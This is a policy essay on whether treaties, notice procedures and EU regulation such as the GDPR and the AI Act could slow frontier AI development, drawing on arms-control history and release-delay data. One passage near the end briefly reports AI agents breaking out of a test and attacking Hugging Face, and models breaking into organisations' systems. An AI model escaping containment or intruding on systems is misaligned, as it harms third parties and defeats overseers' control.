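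Leicht therefore expects agreements to follow a crisis and address one narrow problem. The naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War, and ended once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support. For AI, he imagines agreements following a cyberattack or an engineered disease, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, an arms race that has become too expensive, or mass migration caused by economic disruption. Leaders would negotiate these agreements in a hurry, so he wants researchers to draft small, separable measures now.

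The forecast fits some of what has happened since. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 involves two states, deals with accidents and does not restrict training. But the channel is weak evidence for his view, because governments taking a first step toward something larger would probably also start with a narrow agreement.

Some treaties have also restricted activities in advance. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept military bases off the continent, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. Downs and colleagues could reply that these treaties required little sacrifice, since no great power urgently wanted what it gave up. Prevention seems possible when states lose little by holding back. A halt to frontier training would impose large losses on the companies and countries in the lead, so Leicht's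 pessimism is more persuasive for a training cap than for a narrow ban on a use that nobody relies on yet.

Leicht also treats American indifference as a lasting obstacle, even though he expects governments to change their minds about AI several times. If they do, a treaty that looks impossible one year might gain support the next. He would probably call that support a reaction to events, but anyone trying to delay a particular model would care mainly about whether the reaction came before the model did.

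### Whether treaties are too slow

A negotiation that takes years may end in a different political climate than it began in. Leicht's example is the European AI Act, which started as technical product regulation. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government reopened compromises that specialists had reached, and the Act almost failed.

The Act was also slow to take effect after it passed. It entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026. To get a sense of how much models can change in two years, we can use a measure from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person needs for it, before a model completes it only half the time. If that length doubles every four months, then over 24 months it grows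 by:

2^(24 ÷ 4) = 2⁶ = 64

If a developer's best model could complete 15-minute tasks when the Act entered into force, its best model would be able to complete 16-hour tasks by the time the Commission could impose a fine.

This calculation depends heavily on the doubling time. A doubling time of seven months gives about 11-fold growth, and one of three months gives 256-fold growth. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for success, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to score. A model that succeeds half the time on a 16-hour task is reliable only on much shorter ones. The set contains few very long tasks, so the estimates for the strongest models are uncertain. There is no reason to think that a model that can do tasks 64 times as long is 64 times as dangerous or useful.

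A law can stay relevant as models improve. The Act's strictest duties, for example, depend on a compute threshold, so they apply to models that nobody had designed in 2024. Developers also had legal duties from August 2025 and could prepare for enforcement. The main drawback of the wait for enforcement was that the Commission could not penalise a developer for a model released in the meantime.

Some agreements take effect much faster. Downs and colleagues list the dates when the United States signed its arms control agreements and when each entered into force. The last column below shows how much METR's measure would grow between the two dates if it doubled every four months.

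| Agreement | Signed | In force | Growth during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet "Hot Line" | 20 June 1963 | 20 June 1963 | None |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 1.5-fold |
| Outer Space Treaty | 27 January 1967 | 10 October 1967 | 4-fold |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 33-fold |

The two superpowers could set up a communication line in a day, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to wait for dozens of ratifications. These figures leave out the negotiations before signature, which can take much longer. Still, the United States and China could bring a limit into force within weeks if both wanted it, so the argument that treaties are too slow is stronger against a worldwide treaty than against a deal between the two countries.

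A long wait after signature also gives governments time to change their minds. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements to see why states sign treaties that they then fail to ratify. They found no statistically significant relationship between the share of signatories that failed to ratify and the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty, whether it had dispute procedures, or whether it was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, treaties with more verification mechanisms had a slightly lower share of signatories that failed to ratify.

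Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains the gap. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In 2019 President Trump withdrew the American signature from an arms trade treaty that the United States had never ratified. The longer ratification takes, the more likely a new government is to abandon the treaty.

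The analysis came out of a two-day research event and did not test domestic politics statistically, so it is suggestive at best. It also does not answer Leicht's worry that inspections will deter governments. If a treaty's inspections scared governments away during negotiations, it would never have been signed, and the data would not include it.

### Separating a treaty's effect from its members' wishes

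Suppose 100 states can join a treaty against nuclear weapons. Eighty have no interest in them, and they all join. The other 20 stay out, and five of them build a bomb. The treaty looks very effective, because no member has built a bomb and a quarter of the non-members have, but it has not changed any state's plans. This is a selection effect, and researchers have tried several ways to correct for it.

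The best-known dispute on this question concerns an International Monetary Fund rule on payments. Realism's dominance had kept research on compliance at the margins for decades after the Second World War (Simmons 1998, *Compliance with International Agreements*). *International Law and State Behavior*, a statistical study Beth Simmons published in 2000, examined Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Members could put off accepting it indefinitely, so Simmons could compare those that had accepted with those that had not. She followed more than a hundred countries over about three decades and found that, after accounting for economic circumstances, governments that had accepted the article were less likely to restrict payments. She thought they were protecting their reputations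 with investors and trading partners, and found that they complied more when other countries in their region did.

Jana von Stein challenged this result in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Governments tended to accept Article VIII once they had removed their restrictions and expected to manage without them. Simmons had accounted for the differences she could measure, but a government's commitment to open markets is hard to measure and affects both its decision to sign and its later conduct. When von Stein modelled signing and later conduct together, allowing unmeasured causes to influence both, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. On her account, Article VIII mainly screened governments, identifying those that would have complied anyway.

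Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not show that the treaty has no effect. They also objected that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about unobserved causes. They instead used matching, which pairs each government that signed with a similar one that did not, and again found that signing made restrictions less likely. Matching needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the data, but it cannot correct for unmeasured differences between the governments. Both sides agreed that selection was a danger, and their results differed largely because they handled unmeasured causes differently.

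Researchers have had the same problem with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports a count of 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on them in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that looked similar on this and other variables. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

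If these annual figures stayed constant, a country outside the treaty would have about a 50% chance of starting to pursue nuclear weapons within ten years, while a member would have about an 11% chance.

Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they cannot measure everything that makes a government want nuclear weapons, and governments that want them have reason to hide it. Their checks suggest that an unmeasured difference between countries would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but thinks the question may be impossible to settle with this kind of data. The history is at least consistent with a real effect. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has left the treaty in 50 years, and that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to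 the treaty and its inspections.

The broadest evidence is less encouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined research on many kinds of treaties. Over ten years, Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. According to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to be pooled. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, and the others mostly did not. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend that policymakers use enforcement mechanisms to make other treaties more effective.

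This agrees with the theoretical argument of Downs and colleagues, but the studies are observational, so selection can mislead here too. States that accept penalties may be those that already meant to comply. Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is, for example if governments with poor human rights records join a human rights treaty to improve their image. An average over many kinds of treaty also hides much of the variation among them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have worked well even if most treaties outside trade and finance did not.

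### From many states to a few companies

The nuclear result is about countries that did not have the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union and three others keep their weapons, and powerful members could put pressure on weaker ones that broke the rules. The result therefore supports the idea that an agreement between Washington and Beijing could discourage other countries from starting frontier AI programmes. It is much weaker evidence on whether the United States and China would limit themselves, and most of the delay would have to come from those limits.

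The monetary studies are even less applicable to AI. Investors can punish a government that restricts payments by taking their money elsewhere, but they may reward a country whose companies ignore a limit on training and release better models. The success of trade treaties would also be hard to repeat with AI. Those treaties deal with companies and markets, as an AI agreement would, but many exporters gain from them and lobby to keep them. Fewer groups would have a financial reason to defend a training cap.

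Statistics are also unlikely to settle the question for AI. Fuhrmann and Lupu could compare similar countries inside and outside a treaty, but no other country is similar enough to the United States or China to serve as a comparison, so researchers will have to study particular decisions instead.

The reasoning of Downs and colleagues applies best to AI because it does not require many states. It predicts that two governments will keep shallow limits easily, but will keep deep ones only if they can punish cheating severely or stop it in time. The prediction depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by cheating, which nobody outside those governments knows. A government that believed it could lose control of advanced AI might see little to gain from developing it first.

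Realism also explains little about AI companies. Mearsheimer's theory is about states, which have no authority above them, while companies are subject to governments. If the US or Chinese government wanted a limit, enforcing it on a domestic developer would be ordinary regulation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, however, that companies can move, unlike armies. A developer can withdraw a product from a strict market within days. Moving a frontier data centre is much harder, because the developer needs permission to export the chips and a new site with enough power. Relocation is therefore a bigger problem for rules on releases in one market than for a limit on training that covers both the United States and China.

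## The view that reporting and consultation can change plans without a ban

Downs and colleagues argued that deep limits need strong penalties. Other scholars, usually called institutionalists, think governments will sometimes change their plans if they have to tell each other about them, listen to objections and give reasons, even if nobody can forbid anything. For frontier AI, this might mean requiring notice of a training run or a release without capping its size.

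### Information and reputation

The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the best-known version of the argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepts the realist premise that governments are selfish and have no authority above them, but argues that they still miss deals that would benefit both sides, partly because they know too little about each other.

Keohane illustrates this with an example from the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, and the laundry could dry its washing indoors for $20,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, and both will be better off. But this bargain requires clear legal rights, full information and easy negotiation, and Keohane points out that governments have none of these. He thinks they build international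 institutions largely to make up for this.

A government worried about a rival's next training run might offer something in return for a postponement or extra tests, but it can't bargain over a run that it only learns about afterwards. Advance notice would give it time to make an offer.

Keohane thought concern for reputation did more than fear of retaliation to keep governments to their agreements. Retaliation also harms the government that retaliates, and by the early 1980s members of the main trade agreement had used its provisions for retaliation only once, without success. A government that breaks a rule damages its own reputation, and others will then be slower to make agreements with it, even on unrelated matters.

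Concern for reputation influences a government only if others can see what it is doing, as Keohane notes. Everyone can see a public release, so people would soon find out if a developer skipped the required notice. A training run or a new internal use is easier to hide. Concern for reputation should therefore support a notice rule for releases much better than one for training.

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observed that institutionalists had made little effort to explain how institutions find out whether members comply, although methods vary widely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has inspectors. An AI scheme that relied on developers' own notices would be much easier to deceive.

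### Managing compliance by discussion

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) think that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. In their view, violations more often happen because the text is unclear, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the necessary changes take time. Scholars call this account the managerial theory of compliance. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove that states generally tend to comply, but they say that nobody can prove the realist claim that states comply only when it suits them, either.

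All three problems would probably arise with AI. A duty to report every new model would lead to arguments about whether an update counts as new. Governments would have to make private companies report, and even rich states struggle to control what companies do. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite export controls. Developers and regulators would also need time to set up the procedure.

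Chayes and Chayes recommend openness, technical and financial help, and ways to settle disputes about what a rule means. If a government still does not comply, the other governments ask it for an explanation and answer its excuses one by one. Eventually it must either comply or openly defy a rule it accepted, and Chayes and Chayes think open defiance is uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

One of their examples is a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defence required early-warning radars to be at the edge of the country and face outward. This one was about 700 kilometres from the border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. After years of argument, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

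However, the United States had also made future arms control progress conditional on settling the matter. Threats helped in other cases too. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and the United States hinted at sanctions before Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports. These cases are better evidence that discussion works when backed by threats than that it works alone.

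Consultation may have changed a plan more directly in 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. State Department lawyers argued that force would be lawful only if the Organization of American States, a regional body, approved it. Chayes and Chayes believe this advice contributed to President Kennedy's decision to start with a naval blockade instead of an air strike, though they do not claim it was decisive. Abram Chayes was the State Department's chief lawyer at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he also had some personal reason to believe the lawyers mattered.

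Weak duties can also lead to stronger ones. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required governments to do little more than cooperate on research and share information. Two years later they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals damaging the layer, by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to end that use by the same date. A notice scheme for AI might develop in the same way, but the ozone agreements took five years to get that far, which is a very long time in frontier AI development.

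### Four procedures and the time they take

| Procedure | What it requires | Where it could cost time |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notification | Telling others about a planned training run or release | Between the decision and the step, if there is a waiting period |
| Consultation with affected states | Sending them the plan, then hearing and considering their objections | Between the draft plan and its final approval |
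| Outside review | Letting independent experts examine the plan or the finished model | Before the run or release, and longer if they find something to fix |
| Public reporting | Publishing what the developer did and found | Usually after the step, so any delay affects the next one |

A developer can plan around a notice period by sending the notice early. Outside review is harder to plan around, because nobody knows beforehand what the reviewers will find. Public reporting takes the least time, but reports like those AI companies already publish could delay a later model if they alarmed legislators or customers.

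Governments have a poor record of reporting to each other. Four years after they signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their annual use of ozone-damaging chemicals. Chayes and Chayes explain that most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to report. A company that can train a frontier model would not need such help.

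The *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (U.S. Department of State, 1988) requires the two countries to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile from land or from a submarine. The notice must include the planned date, launch area and impact area, though for a submarine the launch area can be as broad as a quarter of an ocean. The notice remains valid for four days, during which the sender may postpone or cancel the launch without telling the other side.

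The agreement does not let either government object to the other's launches, delay them or inspect the missiles. The two governments promised to consult only about how the agreement was working, and only when both wanted to. They aimed to keep either side from mistaking a test for an attack. Preparing a missile test takes much longer than a day, so the notice requirement probably delayed few tests, if any.

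An agreement this modest can be quick to make. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), both governments had already proposed similar wording for a larger treaty, and the United States suggested in mid-May that they adopt this part separately. They signed it on 31 May, and it took effect the same day.

Some states will not commit even to advance notice. In August 2026, more than 40 countries, led by the United States, called for 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches. China had given several Pacific countries only a few hours' notice of a test in July, and it rejected the call, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). A notice scheme for frontier AI would need China's participation more than almost any other country's.

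The Espoo Convention of 1991, an environmental treaty mostly among European countries, applies to projects such as nuclear power stations and large dams that could do significant harm across a border. The country planning the project must notify the countries affected no later than it informs its own public. It must then send them an environmental assessment, accept comments from their citizens and consult their governments. It must take the results into account and explain its final decision.

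All of this has to happen before the planning country authorises the project, so it can add months if that country starts late. But the affected countries cannot veto the project, and the planning country may build it if it has followed the procedure and considered their objections.

### A 60-day notice

Suppose a rule requires developers to give 60 days' notice before releasing a model, and one developer tests each finished model for 60 days. If it can give notice on the first day of testing, both periods end together and the rule adds no delay. If it has to finish testing first, the rule adds 60 days. For a developer that gives notice at some point during testing:

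added delay = 60 days − days between the notice and the end of testing

Giving notice 45 days before testing ends would therefore add 15 days.

The required contents of the notice may matter more than the length of the notice period. If the notice must include test results, the developer has to finish testing before sending it. If a name and a planned date are enough, the developer can send the notice early, perhaps for several models it may never release. The rule also has to cover changes made after the notice. If any change restarts the 60 days, a developer that finds a minor flaw has a reason not to fix it.

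If a developer with the best model waited 60 days after testing to release it while its rivals did not wait, one of them could easily overtake it before the release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. It found that the lead on this index lasted a median of 49 days from February 2024 to June 2026. Comparing this median with a 60-day wait is only a rough guide, because about half of the leads lasted longer and a developer that narrowly loses its lead on an index may not lose many customers.

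Even so, the developer would have a strong incentive to avoid giving notice. It could describe the model as an update, release it first in countries without the rule, or keep it for its own staff. Giving notice would also warn rivals, who might then hurry their own releases.

The incentive to cheat would be weaker if the rule covered every leading developer. All of them would wait the same 60 days, so their order would mostly stay the same, but each could still gain by being the only one to break the rule. A notice period that ran alongside testing would give developers less reason to cheat, but it would also cause less delay. Downs and colleagues found the same problem with deeper limits on tariffs.

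### Whether a procedure without a veto is a formality

A sceptic could say that developers will treat such procedures as a formality. If nobody can refuse permission, a developer can send the notice, attend the meeting and release the model on the date it had already planned. Neither the 1988 agreement nor the Espoo Convention rules out following the procedure without changing the plan, and this is probably common.

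The objection is weaker if a domestic authority can refuse to approve the project. Under the Espoo Convention, neighbouring countries' objections reach a national authority before it decides whether to approve a project. The authority can reject the project or attach conditions, so those countries can influence the outcome without a veto. American developers do not need a government licence to train or release a frontier model, so foreign objections would mostly go to the developers' own executives. The European Commission is closer to the kind of authority Espoo relies on, because it can request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

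Chayes and Chayes also accept that compliance will be imperfect. They compare treaties to speed limits on American highways, where most communities tolerate drivers going about ten miles an hour over the limit. Tolerating some violations is reasonable for pollution, where the harm usually builds up from many sources, but less so for frontier AI if a single unreported model could do great harm.

Notice and consultation could plausibly delay a release by weeks or a few months if they must come after testing, cover the main competitors and reach someone with the power to act on objections. They are less likely to delay training, which outsiders may not know about.

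### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of a treaty, sceptics and institutionalists disagree on five questions that past evidence can help answer. The first is whether access to a large market binds developers. If it does, European rules should have changed when companies release their models. The second is whether promises bind developers, or whether companies keep only the pledges that are easy to keep. The third is whether rivals can agree on real limits, as the United States and China would have to under a treaty. The fourth concerns older technologies such as nuclear weapons, which all three groups can cite. They disagree about whether institutions restrained these technologies or governments had little wish to go further. The fifth is which way international procedures move domestic opinion.

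## European Union rules and the release dates of AI models

The EU can shut a developer out of a large market, so it is the existing institution most likely to have delayed frontier models. Its rules have delayed some releases, mostly because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law the EU adopted in 2016. The AI Act has so far had much less effect on release dates.

### Which models came late

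The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Its researchers listed 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They counted a model as late if it reached the EU or the UK after the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

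| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or never came | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for Claude 3 Opus, on the web only | None |
| Public releases that came late or never came, January to May 2026 | None | None |

European consumers had to wait for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index during the delay. But European developers could build products on the model from the same day as Americans.

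GovAI tentatively judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, though not always the only one. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. The 68 cases appear to combine the two markets, because 11% and 7% of the 375 releases are about 41 and 26, which add up to roughly 68. If so, a model that came late to both markets is counted twice. Even if all 12 cases that GovAI did not attribute mainly to regulation were in the EU, regulation would still be the main cause of about 29 EU cases, or 8% of all releases.

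Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. An essay by Oona Lagercrantz for CEPA, an American think tank, gives examples. Google postponed the European release of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. In 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they submitted an objection form. Meta paused the plan after the Irish regulator said it would break the GDPR.

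A regulator can also interrupt a service that people already use. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, according to *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024).

Delays became rarer over time. GovAI suggests that this was because companies had built up their compliance departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had explained how the law applied to language models. For example, King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Roundup* (2025) describes a December 2024 opinion from European data protection authorities on when a model counts as anonymous, how a developer can justify using personal data, and whether unlawful training makes later use of the model unlawful. If uncertainty caused many of the delays, a strict but clear rule may delay releases less than a vague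 one.

The difference between the EU and the UK supports the same conclusion, because their data protection laws are similar. GovAI attributes the higher EU figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification. The UK regulator has since negotiated changes. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* reports that ten companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have improved their data protection practices or agreed to do so.

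### What release dates leave out

GovAI compared release dates in different markets, so its figures would miss any model that a company held back everywhere until it was ready for Europe. The researchers had only public sources on companies' motives, and companies write many of those sources themselves. GovAI's technical reports receive extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

The percentages also give minor releases the same weight as flagship models. They cover four American companies and no Chinese or European developers. They do not measure whether any company postponed, shrank or cancelled a training run.

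GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data cover only the first ten months of the Act's duties on general-purpose models, before the Commission could enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* that the researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers.

### Caution or pressure on lawmakers

Companies say they delay European launches out of legal caution. According to Lagercrantz, many European policymakers think the companies do it to make a political point and undermine the rules.

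Meta's decision in 2024 not to release a version of its Llama model in the EU that could handle images, audio and video supports both readings. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". But ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out that Meta planned to release the same model in the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR. Meta said it treated the two differently because the EU was slower to apply its laws. The technology commentator M. G. Siegler suspected that the decision was at least partly a way to put pressure on regulators. That September, Meta drafted an open letter urging the EU to modernise the GDPR, and more than 50 companies signed it.

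Delaying a launch to pressure lawmakers can be expensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that AI companies earn their margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period. Ball was writing about American restrictions, but the same reasoning applies to companies that sell model access in Europe.

Meta had less to lose because it offered Llama under an open licence. It also had the highest rate of delays and non-releases, which we would expect if some were meant as pressure. But Meta also had unusually good reason to worry about privacy law, because it wanted to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. Its record therefore doesn't settle whether any of the delays and non-releases were meant as pressure.

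Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from Europe, citing an EU competition law, and then began to introduce them. OpenAI brought its voice mode to Europe after doubts about whether the AI Act allowed software to recognise emotions from speech. These later releases don't settle why the companies had delayed either, since the companies may have finished their legal work or decided that holding out was costing too much.

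European officials were at least willing to accept some delay. Věra Jourová, the commissioner who led work on the GDPR, said that products might arrive one or two months, or even half a year, later than elsewhere. The rules contributed to the delay even if companies meant it as pressure on the EU, but in that case it could end without any change in the product.

### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

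Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026), providers of models above the Act's compute threshold must also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, reduce large-scale risks, protect the model from cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) includes help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over the model among these risks.

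In July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus left these duties unchanged. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit checks, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code. Developers that don't sign it still have to obey the Act.

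None of these duties requires a developer to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Act would therefore delay a release mainly if the developer had to fix a problem found in the required tests, or if the Commission intervened.

The Commission's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, go beyond restricting or recalling a model. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent of a year's revenue is about 11 days' worth. If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine equals this much European revenue:

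0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 55 days

If all those European sales depended on one model, losing access to the market for more than about two months would cost more than the fine. The power to restrict a model is therefore a bigger threat than the fine.

The power to recall a model works best on models that run on the developer's own computers, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it after a recall. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that Chinese open models are catching up with the most advanced models and are harder for Western regulators to control.

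### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48 describes all these companies' replies as being about safety, but Mondaq's fuller account suggests that most had to answer questions about training data and copyright.

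The requests put little immediate pressure on release dates. The AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can run its own evaluation of a model. It is building secure test environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

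The safety questions followed a summer in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic models broke into three organisations' systems. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She did not order any company to withdraw a system.

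*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and added that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached. The investigation seems to have consisted of questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the Office had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday and could still open investigations.

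Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Developers cannot report incidents they have missed, and in her view the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

By early December 2026, there were still no public reports of a fine, recall or order against a frontier model under the Act, or of a developer changing a release date because of it. The enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was the further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and a call from civil society groups for full enforcement. A new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, but it restricts a particular use of AI.

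Four months is a short time for EU enforcement. The Commission has supervised large online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, since April 2023. By December 2026 it had made 20 preliminary findings of violations and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It had also closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised to make illegal content easier to report. So the Commission may get an AI developer to change its practices without fining it, but a case that takes years would be too slow to delay a model that its developer will replace within months.

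So far, the Act has had a clearer effect on disclosure than on release dates. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no published summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026, seven months after the duty to summarise training data began. When enforcement began in August, researchers at Ireland's AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 summaries, including some from Google and Anthropic, and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Some companies probably published sooner because enforcement was approaching, and they could do so without changing a model or its release date.

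### Europe's wait for Mythos

Europe also waited for one important model because its developer restricted access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws in software, to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the British AI Security Institute was soon testing it. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, and even that agency could not test the model.

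After the EU lobbied for it, Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides then argued for months about what kind of access, and a temporary American restriction on foreign use complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The British institute did not get the newer version either.

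Reports differ on the length of the delay because they measure it from different dates. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives five months, which is about the time since the April preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) gives three months, measured from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners.

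GovAI found no evidence that regulation delayed Mythos. It lists Mythos among the models that companies released only to selected users, and thinks American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation is. At first, the AI Act did little to give European officials access to a model that worried them. ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Those powers may have helped, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

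### European dates and global plans

European regulators have sometimes affected what companies do elsewhere. Brazil's data protection authority followed Ireland's in stopping Meta from training on users' data, and lifted its suspension after Meta made changes, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). Meta AI launched in Brazil in October 2024. Neither decision limited the size of Meta's training runs or its use of other data.

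The AI Act has left fewer signs of this kind. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still followed GDPR terms in their privacy policies, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act in a related document. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and more outside evaluation without mentioning Europe, although Constantin notes that EU law already required much of what he proposed. The omission is weak evidence, since he was writing mainly for Washington and other developers.

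Most of the known delays affected release dates in Europe but not in the United States. Companies could launch at home, withhold a product from Europe while they dealt with regulators, and continue training. Based on public evidence, the conditions for access to the European market have changed what companies disclose, some of the data they train on, and when some Europeans get a model, but they have not visibly slowed frontier development.

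## Summit commitments, company reports and the pauses of 2026

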